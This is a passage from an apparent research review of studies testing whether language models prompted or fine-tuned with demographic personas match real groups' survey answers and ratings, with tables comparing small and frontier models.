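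A panel of models would also understate how much people disagree. Ratings varied about twice as much between participants as between models, and the same reduced variation appears when models simulate groups. Mahmud and colleagues compare the models with the average of all participants, without separating participants by age, race or gender, so the results can't show which group's judgements the models match best.

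## Tests of frontier models with personas

SimBench includes closed models, and Schäfer and colleagues gave personas to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither study measured whether naming a group made a model's answers more like that group's. Several newer studies come closer to measuring this. Few cover the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, because developers release models faster than researchers can publish comparisons with people.

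### Customs and personal preferences in five countries

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested models on situations where a local custom conflicts with personal preference. For example, a dinner guest in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, as custom expects, or leave some food on the plate. The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would personally do and what would be socially appropriate. The models answered the same two questions, first without a persona and then with one matching a participant's country and demographics.

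The closed model was GPT-5.4-mini, a small, cheap model from the generation before GPT-6. The five open models have 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, the error is the difference between how often the model and people followed custom, averaged over the two questions. The last two columns show how often the model chose the personal preference when asked what it would do itself. The published errors imply that people chose the personal preference about 27% of the time.

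| | Error, no persona | Error, persona | Chose preference, no persona | Chose preference, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | .145 | .107 | 13.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 8B | .091 | .107 | 24.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 4B | .188 | .146 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| OLMo 7B | .278 | .217 | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Mistral 7B | .158 | .168 | 42.6% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | .092 | .128 | 38.6% | 45.3% |

Borah and colleagues write that personas improved the match for Qwen and OLMo and worsened it for GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. But in their own figures, GPT's error fell by about a quarter with personas. That figure may be wrong, since GPT and Llama have identical errors with personas on both questions, which looks like a copying mistake. However, GPT's choices also suggest that personas improved its match. On the personal question, the persona moved its rate from 13.6% to 26.4%, almost exactly the human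 rate.

A model can match people's overall rate and still make many errors on individual situations, though. Without a persona, it gives one answer per situation, so it can't closely match the spread of people's answers on any situation that divides them. Llama still has an error of only 0.030 on personal choices, because the measure compares overall rates, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers also tested whether a model's personas disagreed most on the situations that divided people most. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT.

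The paper also reports that models did better on questions about norms than on questions about personal choice, which is true when the score is how often a model picks the majority's answer. People followed custom about three-quarters of the time, so a model that nearly always follows custom will usually agree with the majority. But when the score is the error in rates, the average over the six models with personas is almost the same for norms (0.144) as for personal choices (0.147).

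Borah and colleagues also ran larger versions of the open models, including a 70B Llama, but didn't compare them with people. The study therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between GPT and the small models.

### A gain at 8B that larger models did not share

For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 multiple-choice questions about the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. They asked the questions in English and Igbo, without a persona and with ten personas that combined five roles (including a professor, a widowed woman and a teenage boy) with two Nigerian states.

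The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the difference between the best and worst roles. GPT-OSS 20B is missing because it returned no answer about 60% of the time.

| | No persona | With personas | Range between roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | 70.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 71.6 | 71.8 | 1.5 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 93.2 | 87.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5 | 78.6 | 2.6 |
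| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6 | 89.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 93.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2 | 98.3 | 0.4 |

This is the most direct case of a persona result at 8B that failed to carry over. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, personas added 10 points of accuracy and the choice of role mattered, but neither result held for the two closed models.

Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the other 8B Llama gained almost nothing. Gemini could have gained at most 1.8 points, since it already answered 98.2% of the questions correctly. The 70B Llama is more informative because it could have gained up to 18.5 points but lost 2.9. Uzor and colleagues call GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash frontier models, but both are cheaper models, released in 2024 and early 2025, and are several generations behind the models of late 2026.

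Every role improved Llama 3.1 8B's performance, by 8.1 to 12.8 points. The researchers suggest that a persona simply prompts this model to answer more carefully. That is plausible, since star signs and house numbers changed GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings in Schäfer and colleagues' placebo test. However, the Igbo study did not include a placebo.

### Correct answers and a group's answers

The Igbo test measures factual accuracy, not how closely a persona's answers match those of the group it represents. Like a bias test, it has the same target for every persona, here 100% correct. If only 60% of Igbo teenagers knew what the five-piece kola nut means, a teenage persona that always answered correctly would be 40 percentage points more accurate than the teenagers it represents.

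Llama 3.1 8B's extra 10 points could therefore mean that its answers became more like those of Igbo people or less like them, and Gemini's near-perfect score doesn't show that it can answer as a teenager would.

Multiple-choice accuracy also overstates what the models know. Uzor and colleagues asked the models, without personas, to explain their answers to 59 of the questions, and one native speaker graded the explanations. Gemini picked the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%.

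In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) had language models write answers as personas from Bangladesh. A low-resource setting is one whose language makes up little of models' training text. Each persona specified a gender, a religion or support for one of the two main parties, and real members of these groups answered the same questions. Topics included the 1971 Liberation War, secularism and women's roles. Three Bangladeshi annotators judged whether each answer was full or only partial.

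People gave full answers about 87% of the time. GPT-5 did so 61.7% of the time, the highest rate of the seven models, followed by GPT-4.1 (56.9%), Grok 3 (55.5%), Llama 3.3 (52.1%), GPT-4o (49.4%), DeepSeek-V3 (45.6%) and Jamba 1.5 Large (37.3%). GPT-5, the most recent model in the study, dates from August 2025 and was more than a year old by December 2026.

All the models did worse with the female persona than with the male one. Each model answered only 30 questions with each gender persona, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and a small gap in any one model is weak evidence of a real difference.

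These grades don't measure agreement with a group either. A persona can explain a view fully even if hardly any women in Bangladesh hold it, and a real woman's brief answer can be graded as partial. The study also has no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether naming the group helped.

The difference in tone is better evidence that the models' answers don't match people's. On a scale that rates how happy words are, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and people's averaged 5.60. The models used words such as "freedom" and "harmony" more often than people did, and words such as "violence" and "corruption" less often.

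### When a model's estimate beats human raters

Models appear to do much better when they estimate a group's average judgement. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared each estimate with the ratings of at least 50 members of that group. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

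This is possible because one person's rating is a noisy guide to a group. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of k members' yes-or-no ratings has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k. A model's expected squared error is b² + v, where b is its bias (how far its estimates are off on average) and v is how much they vary when the question is repeated. The model is the better estimator when

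b² + v < p(1 − p)/k

Models give nearly the same estimate each time, so v is small. When a group is divided over a comment, the right-hand side is large unless many people rate the comment.

The bar is low when few group members rate the comment. If the group is evenly split and four members rate it, the right-hand side is 0.0625, so a model passes if its typical error is below 25 percentage points. With 50 raters, its typical error would have to be below about 7 points.

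The models also predicted the group's view better than people did, including people who belonged to the group. People guessed less accurately about groups other than their own, especially when women predicted men's judgements. A model is therefore most useful when a researcher can collect only a few ratings, the group is broad, and its members are hard to recruit.

The advantage weakens as groups get smaller or more specific. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, GPT-OSS 120B's error rose steadily as the researchers added attributes to the group's description. The error was also generally higher for less common racial groups. GPT-OSS 120B is an open model from 2025, so newer models may have smaller errors.

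People are still better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. For personas, predicting these differences matters more than estimating each group's average accurately, because when two groups agree on most comments, a model can estimate both averages well while predicting poorly where the groups differ.

Larger models usually made better estimates, but some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other families. Letting a model reason first sometimes made its estimates worse. After reading the reasoning, Amin and colleagues concluded that the models tended to drift away from estimating people's reactions and toward applying a definition of toxicity.

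### Why an average is an easier target than a distribution

For a yes-or-no question, the percentage who say yes gives the whole distribution, so the two targets are the same. On a longer scale, groups can have the same average but different distributions, as the men and women who rated the Reddit comment did. In an extreme case, half a group chooses 1 on a five-point scale, half chooses 5, and every persona answers 3. The simulated average is correct, but s is only 0.5 and no persona gives an answer that a real member gave.

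The earth mover's distance is never smaller than the gap between the two averages, but it can be much larger. An accurate average is therefore necessary for a good match but doesn't guarantee one. With five options, a model has to get four separate shares right instead of one number.

Simulating a group one persona at a time is even harder. People with the same demographics disagree for reasons that aren't included in the persona, and a model that gives only the most likely answer for each persona doesn't reproduce that disagreement.

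*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports this pattern in GPT-5.4, a model from the generation before GPT-6. Its simulated samples gave moderately accurate averages but understated how much opinions varied. A faster method that uses long prompts to request many answers at once did at least as well as the usual slow method, but the results of both differed clearly from the human samples.

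### Group differences in the newest models

The newest study of how a frontier model represents particular groups is *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, November 2026). It tested GPT-6.1-Sol, one version behind GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two latest models. No comparable test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 seems to have appeared yet.

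The researchers copied the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents into personas. Each persona answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table shows the results as multiples of the human figure, so 1 is a perfect match.

| | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
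| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated the differences between parties the most and reduced the variation within each party the most. Relative to the spread within parties, its Democratic and Republican personas were more than five times as far apart as real Democrats and Republicans. The figures imply that party explains roughly 10% of the variation in real people's answers and about three-quarters of the variation in the personas' answers.

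Bang and colleagues conclude that the problem does not shrink as models get larger, but tests of three models from different developers, one of undisclosed size, are not enough to establish that. GPT-6.1-Sol also answered all 14 questions in one reply, whereas the open models answered each question separately. Answers given in one reply may be more consistent because later ones can depend on earlier ones, which could explain some of the correlation between issues. It less obviously explains the wide gap between parties.

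The result shows that a recent frontier model can overshoot when a persona names a party, much as the instruction-tuned open models did when a persona named a race. Every persona included a party label, so it is unknown whether the label brought GPT-6.1-Sol closer to Democrats and Republicans than it would have been without one.

GPT-6-Sol, an earlier 2026 model in the same line, also makes members of a group too similar. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 3.7% to 7.6% of the time. Two GPT-6-Sol personas matched on these traits did so 46% to 47% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, the figure was 51% to 93%.

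The same study compares personas directly with real groups. On four questions about environmental policy, the share of male personas choosing the first option differed from the share of real men choosing it by 5, 26, 31 and 40 percentage points. On climate strategy, 98% of male personas chose the first option, compared with 67% of men.

Frontier models reproduce the effects of some persona attributes better than others. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) audited mid-2026 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by changing one persona attribute at a time. Changing role or education shifted the answers in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Changing gender added a small difference that did not exist among people. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the woman persona had a similar effect on offensiveness ratings in the open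 models they tested, so this weakness is not confined to small models.

Performance also varies by topic. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 and models from the Gemini, Claude and Qwen families track differences in values between countries. The models did best on questions such as the importance of God. They were weak on trust in institutions and the fairness of elections, and Qwen's answers on trust moved slightly in the wrong direction on average.

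### Charitable judgements at every size

Newer Claude models appear only in a test of overall match. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (October 2026), Wu and Shi gave personas to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. In December, the first three were still Anthropic's latest Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Fable 5.1 was one version behind. Each persona had an age, a gender and a student status. Answering as these personas, the models judged why a doctor had reported a colleague for billing an insurer for treatment that never took place.

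All four models judged the doctor's motives more charitably than people did. On a six-point scale, they rated the wish to help others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher and the wish to harm or humiliate someone 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. The same researchers had earlier found this bias in five older models, including Llama 3.1 8B, so its direction is the same from an 8B model to Claude Fable 5.1. Its size isn't strictly comparable between the two sets of models, because the older ones rated all the motives in one reply.

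The models may need more of a reason before they suggest malice. Asked about a similar story set in an insurance company, 8.5% to 16.3% of people suggested in their own words that an employee wanted to harm or embarrass colleagues. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 suggested this in at most 1% of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%.

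Wu and Shi compare the average of all personas with the average of all participants. They don't compare female personas with women or student personas with students, so the personas could have improved or worsened the match with those groups.

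## Training on human survey and rating data

The persona studies changed only the prompt. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on people's answers, which helps to explain why small models do poorly. An 8B model may have too few parameters to represent how groups differ, or its earlier training may have left it unable to express what it has learned. If a small model matches a large one after fine-tuning on human answers, a lack of parameters can't be the main problem.

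### Poll results as training examples

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on the results of 3,229 Pew questions. They paired the questions with 22 groups, such as Southerners, Hindus and people earning under $30,000, which gave about 70,000 training examples. Each prompt identifies the group by an answer to an earlier question, such as "South" for region, and then gives the survey question. The target is the share of the group that chose each option.

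Training reduces the KL divergence between the share of a group that chose each answer and the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose 40% of Southerners chose an option that the model gives a probability of 10%. That option adds 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.55, to the divergence, so training raises its probability.

The researchers tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew polls and on 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's, where lower is better. An even spread of answers scores 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the GSS, and a fresh sample of the same people would score about 0.03 on both.

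| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, prompted | .173 | .170 | .153 | .138 |
| Pew, trained | .106 | .102 | .096 | .094 |
| GSS, prompted | .206 | .196 | .187 | .160 |
| GSS, trained | .121 | .113 | .115 | .096 |

After training, both 7B models matched people's answers better than the prompted 70B model. Training also shrank the gap between Mistral 7B and Llama 70B, from 0.015 to 0.002 on the Pew questions but only from 0.027 to 0.019 on the GSS. The larger model therefore kept more of its advantage on questions from another organisation, which are closer to what a researcher with a new questionnaire would be using.

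These models differ in more than size, so the cleanest comparison is between Llama 2 7B and 13B. The 13B model's small lead was about the same before and after training. Suh and colleagues searched for the best training settings for the smaller models but not for the 70B model, which might have improved further with better settings.

The prompted 70B model is also a weak baseline, because it is a base model scored on its answer probabilities. On SimBench, instruction-tuned models of that size did much better by writing out percentages, so the comparison with the 70B model doesn't show that a trained 7B model beats a large model at its best.

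The chat version of Llama 2 7B gives the clearest sign that earlier training causes some of the failures. With a persona prompt, its distance on the Pew questions was 0.308, far worse than if it had spread its probability evenly across the answers, because it put most of it on one letter. After fine-tuning, the distance was 0.109, almost the same as the base version's 0.106. On the GSS, the fine-tuned chat version was still worse than the base version (0.148 against 0.121).

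The training target also matters. When the researchers trained the base version on only each group's most popular answer, its distance on the Pew questions was 0.163, hardly better than with prompting.

More training data would probably reduce the error further. A quarter of the examples gave about three-quarters of the gain, and the error kept falling at similar rates in the 7B and 13B models. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B's error to 0.07, but they extrapolate from only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

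### New groups and the steering effect

Training also improved Llama 2 7B on groups missing from the training data. For these new groups, it closed an average of 43% of the gap between the prompted model's distance and that of a fresh human sample, compared with 38% to 54% for the 22 groups in the data. For example, the distance for people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115, although the training data named no age groups. The gains were smallest for people whose race was recorded as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

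Suh and colleagues compared the model's predictions for each group with the real answers of every other group, to check that the model hadn't just become better at predicting Americans in general. If the model uses the group's name, its predictions for postgraduates should match postgraduates' answers best, those of people with a college degree slightly less well, and those of people who left school early worst.

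The prompted model showed no such pattern, but the trained one did for both education and age, even though its training data covered only two of the six education levels. This is better evidence of a steering effect than the same kind of model showed with prompting alone. It also fits Robbani's finding that a 7B model can represent how groups differ but hardly use that information. The researchers show this pattern only for Llama 2 7B, so it is unknown whether a trained 70B model would use the name better.

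### Matching the spread or the likeliest answer

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on individual answers from 170 American experiments and tested them on 40 others. The distance between the model's answers and people's answers fell from 0.219 to 0.153 for the 8B model and from 0.205 to 0.151 for the 14B model, so size made little difference after training. Size also made little difference in several of the psychology experiments on which Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

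Both models also beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.174. But GPT-4o improved to 0.161 when given five example answers, cutting the 8B model's lead from 12% to 5%.

Training made both models slightly worse at predicting individuals, which is to be expected. If 70% of a group answer yes, a model that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time. One that predicts yes at random 70% of the time matches the group's split but is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

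The benefits were uneven across groups. In the 8B model, the average distance for demographic groups fell by 28.5%, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups fell by only 10.6%, so the gap grew by roughly a quarter relative to the average distance.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* illustrates the drawback of aiming for individual accuracy. The study trained a 9B Qwen and a 70B Tulu (a Llama-based model) to prefer the answer a World Values Survey respondent gave over a different one. On new questions, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 53.0% for the 9B model and from 49.7% to 57.9% for the 70B model. The gap between them more than halved, and the 9B model roughly matched GPT-4o (52.8%). But matching GPT-4o is a low bar, because always choosing each question's most popular answer is right 52.6% of the time.

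The trained 70B model was the most accurate, but its answers had only half the spread of people's. The figure was 11% in Nigeria and 70% to 87% in the five Western countries tested. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale. Sampling from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer hardly changed the spread, so the preference training is the more likely cause.

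Ordinary fine-tuning need not have this effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on three surveys and measured how often two answers to the same prompt matched. Before training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people in the same group did. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human rate on every survey. With fewer examples, one model that had started close to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate before recovering.

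This measure reflects only how much answers vary. If people split 80/20 on a question and a model splits 20/80, two of the model's answers are as likely to match each other as two people's answers are.

A test on 22 new survey questions suggests that training may mainly add variety to a model's answers. According to *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), two fine-tuned models ranked the questions by average answer no better than a prompted model did (correlations of 0.69 and 0.64, against 0.71). They were better at ranking questions by how much people disagreed (0.44 and 0.43, against 0.31). Their answers had an average variance of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for humans and 0.06 for the prompted model.

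### Learning about raters, not groups

Results for demographic information are less encouraging on rating tasks. *Beyond Demographics* trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person gave a text. The data cover five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

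When the model had already trained on other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little on every task. A rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID did not improve them further. The ID is arbitrary, but it lets the model connect a rater with their past ratings, of which there were about 30 to 35 per person on most tasks.

The small gain from demographics came mostly from identifying individual raters. It was largest for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, such as the only Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. Common combinations, such as White women in their fifties with a college degree, showed no consistent gain. Neither demographics nor rater IDs helped with raters who were not in the training data.

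This is compatible with the gains on opinion polls. Suh and colleagues predicted the answers of whole groups, where personal differences average out, and their groups included political parties and religions. The rating study predicted one person's ratings at a time, and in its test on new raters, the offensiveness model had been trained on only 183 people, a small sample for learning how groups differ.

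The researchers trained only 7B and 8B models, so their results don't show whether size matters after training. They also prompted a 70B Llama, and adding demographics to the prompt slightly improved its predictions on three tasks and worsened them on two. If a rater's demographics contain little information about their ratings, a larger model can't extract much more from them.

### Correcting the answers instead of the model

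Another method, which takes less compute, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) takes answer distributions from 15 models and fits a regression that predicts the percentage of people who chose an option from the model's percentage for it. For example, if a model gives four options 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, the correction might change them to 40%, 22%, 22% and 16%. The correction uses no information about the question or the group, so it can make answers less extreme but can't add information about what people think.

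The table shows s, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three surveys, for prompts with a persona. "Sampled" means counting five single answers.

| | Sampled | Sampled, corrected | Stated | Stated, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 63.8 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 67.7 | 85.9 | 78.7 | 86.1 |
| Mistral Large | 62.3 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.4 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 86.6 |
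| OLMo 2 7B | 65.0 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 85.3 |

Calibration raised scores by 16.3% on average and usually needed only one to ten human distributions. With stated distributions, the gap between OLMo 7B and Claude shrank from 10.7 points to 2.2. Kambhatla and colleagues found no clear pattern by size within model families, although larger models performed well more consistently across surveys and methods.

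The detailed results suggest that the corrected scores are similar because the correction discarded the models' answers, rather than because the small model already held nearly as much relevant information as the large ones. On the World Values Survey without personas, nine of the 15 corrected scores for these five models are exactly 80.3. That could happen if the correction gave every option the same number regardless of the model's answer, which produces an even spread. A few examples would be enough to learn such a correction.

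The changes by group fit this explanation too. Without a persona, Llama 90B's stated distributions scored 94.7 for Northern Europe and 74.0 for South America. After calibration, the scores were 84.8 and 84.4, so the gap nearly closed, partly because the match with Northern Europeans got worse. Across the three surveys, calibration improved the match for about 70% to 80% of groups, but each group had only four to six test examples, and few of the changes were significant.

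Researchers who already have some answers to the question they want to predict could use those answers as the prediction. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) found that earlier fine-tuning methods improved little on this baseline. Its larger model usually did better than its smaller one after training but not with prompting alone, the reverse of the pattern between Mistral 7B and Llama 70B.

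### Matching each question but not the links between them

Scoring a model one question at a time doesn't measure whether it reproduces how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a group want lower taxes and half want more public spending, but few want both. A model that answers each question separately could match both of those halves while showing about a quarter of the group wanting both.

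| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes only | 45% | 25% |
| More spending only | 45% | 25% |
| Both | 5% | 25% |
| Neither | 5% | 25% |

On each question, 50% of people and 50% of the model's answers are in favour, so s is 1 for both questions. But the correlation between the two views is −0.8 among people and zero in the model, so voters who want both are five times as common in the model as among people.

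Williams and colleagues used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to compare persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model each fine-tuned on one group's Reddit posts. On 193 World Values Survey questions, the fine-tuned versions matched people's answers better than the persona prompts did for eight of ten groups.

The researchers then calculated how strongly the groups' average answers to each pair of questions were correlated, and compared the pattern with the pattern in the human data. Two random halves of the human data agreed almost perfectly (0.999), while persona prompting scored 0.158 and fine-tuning 0.090. The fine-tuned versions were slightly closer in the size of the correlations, so neither method was clearly better, and both were very far from the human data.

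The test is limited because it covers only one small model, trained on Reddit posts rather than survey answers. It also measures links across ten group averages, whereas the tax example concerns individuals.

Training on polls as Suh and colleagues did also wouldn't teach a model of any size how one person's answers to different questions are linked, because each example contains only one question and the group's overall answers. A model could learn these links by predicting each answer from the same person's earlier ones, but having the earlier answers available doesn't guarantee realistic links. GPT-6.1-Sol had them available because it gave all its answers in one reply, and it still greatly exaggerated the links.

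## Differences other than size between small and frontier models

Frontier models differ from the usual 8B research model in how their developers train, build and deploy them. A finding at 8B might therefore not hold for a frontier model, even if the number of parameters made no difference. A 7B model trained on poll results matched people's answers better than a prompted 70B model did, so training can matter more than size.

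### Spreading probability and concentrating it

Pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation of a text. If 60% of writers continue a sentence one way and 40% another, the best prediction gives those continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, so a base model has to give every common answer some probability.

Instruction tuning usually also includes a stage in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to raise its average score, or reward. Suppose the reward for an answer is the share of raters who prefer it, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A model that answers A with probability q then has an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is 0.52 if the model matches the raters (q = 0.6) and 0.60 if it always answers A, so the reward is highest when the model never gives the minority's answer.

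Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard result for the best compromise between reward and penalty. With two answers, it comes to

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × e^(βΔ)

where Δ is A's lead in reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The table applies this to a model that starts out matching three groups exactly. It assumes that a persona's reward for an answer is the share of its group who chose that answer. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of A answers.

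| | Group X (60/40) | Group Y (45/55) | Group Z (55/45) | X minus Y | X minus Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 45 | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| β = 10 | 92 | 23 | 77 | 69 | 15 |
| β = 30 | 100 | 4 | 96 | 96 | 4 |
| No penalty | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With no penalty, training makes the model always give each group's majority answer. X and Y have opposite majorities, so this exaggerates their difference from 15 points to 100. It also erases the 5-point difference between X and Z, which have the same majority, and flattens all three groups by making each look unanimous.

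The gap between X and Z also triples before it disappears. Two models of the same size could therefore give opposite results for the same pair of groups because one developer tuned its model harder. Developers rarely disclose how hard they tune frontier models, so we can only guess where those models belong in this table.

However, preference data usually pool many raters instead of giving each persona its own reward. If A's reward is 0.2 higher for every persona, all three groups answer A more than 99% of the time at β = 30, so naming the group makes almost no difference.

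In tests on planning problems, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserved some of the original variety in a model's answers, whereas variety kept falling without it.

Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the direction of the KL divergence that each kind of training minimises. Pretraining averages over people's answers, so the model is penalised heavily for missing one of them. Tuning averages over the model's own answers, so leaving an answer out carries no penalty. But on a question with two options, the direction alone can't narrow the answers, because the divergence in either direction reaches zero only when the model matches its target exactly. The target must already be narrower than people's answers, and maximising reward makes it so. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement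 Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, and argues that flawed rewards don't fully explain it.

### Exaggeration in Llama and Claude

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave personas to two Llama and two Claude models and asked them questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. For each question, they calculated the share of variation in answers that group membership explains, from 0 to 1. Their stereotyping index is the model's figure minus the human one, so a positive value means group membership explains more of the variation in the model's answers than in people's.

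Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The table shows the median index when models gave one answer per persona.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS | .026 | .051 | .048 | .081 |
| World Values Survey | .030 | .136 | .087 | .107 |

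The smallest model has the lowest index on both surveys. That may reflect erratic answers rather than a more accurate simulation of the groups, since random variation within a group lowers the index. On the GSS, Llama 8B predicted individuals' answers correctly 50% of the time, compared with 56% to 59% for the others. The number of questions and groups behind each median also varies by model.

The index also rises when a model flattens groups, although Chen and colleagues describe this result as the opposite of flattening. Suppose group membership explains 10% of the variation among people. If a model keeps the same gaps between groups but halves the standard deviation within them, that share rises to about 31%. The models also inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, so flattening can't be the whole explanation. Pew Research Center describes both faults in a 2026 question-and-answer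 article on AI and polling, where it says AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

### Can tuning weaken a persona?

The comparisons of released base and instruction-tuned models can't show which part of tuning changed the effect of a persona. Dierking and colleagues controlled the training. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to favour one side, then tested them on new questions, including some on topics absent from the training data.

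The models soon answered from the trained side on nearly all the new questions. With further training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. This happened with training on example answers and with two preference-based methods, and sooner when the penalty was weaker.

Refusals explained little of the loss. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed the simpler test of identifying which of the two actions expressed the requested value. After the researchers briefly trained the Llama on that identification task, its success at both tasks rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers mostly stayed on the side it had earlier been trained to favor. The two tasks have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format. Even so, the model still had the capacity to represent the other view,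 and a larger model might lose and regain that view in the same way.

This is good evidence that one-sided training can weaken steering, but weaker evidence that it has done so in frontier models. Developers train those models on many objectives at once, and GPT-4.1 mini was still highly steerable after OpenAI's tuning. The instructions also stated which value to follow, whereas a demographic persona only names a group, and the model has to infer what its members think.

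### Training data

Ziems and colleagues tested 35 released models, ranging from those trained on ordinary web text to those whose developers added synthetic text (text written by other models). Developers of frontier models disclose even less about their training data than about their tuning.

More text about a group should help a model predict the group's members, as the results for dialects and regions suggest. A frontier developer that collects more text in Burmese or Urdu could improve the match with people in Myanmar or Pakistan without making the model larger. Synthetic text might worsen the match if it contains mostly majority views. Both effects are plausible, but no study in this report isolates either one.

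Differences in training date could also distort comparisons. A newer model is more likely to have been trained on a survey's published results, which would inflate its score. But if opinions have changed since the survey, a model trained on text reflecting current views would score worse. Chen and colleagues used GSS answers from 2016 onwards partly to reduce the first problem, but all four models are recent enough that their training data could include many of those results.

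### Small models that learn from large ones

Developers train many small models partly to imitate the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. Meta trained Llama 3.2 3B partly on the predictions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, and Google used distillation for the Gemma 3 models.

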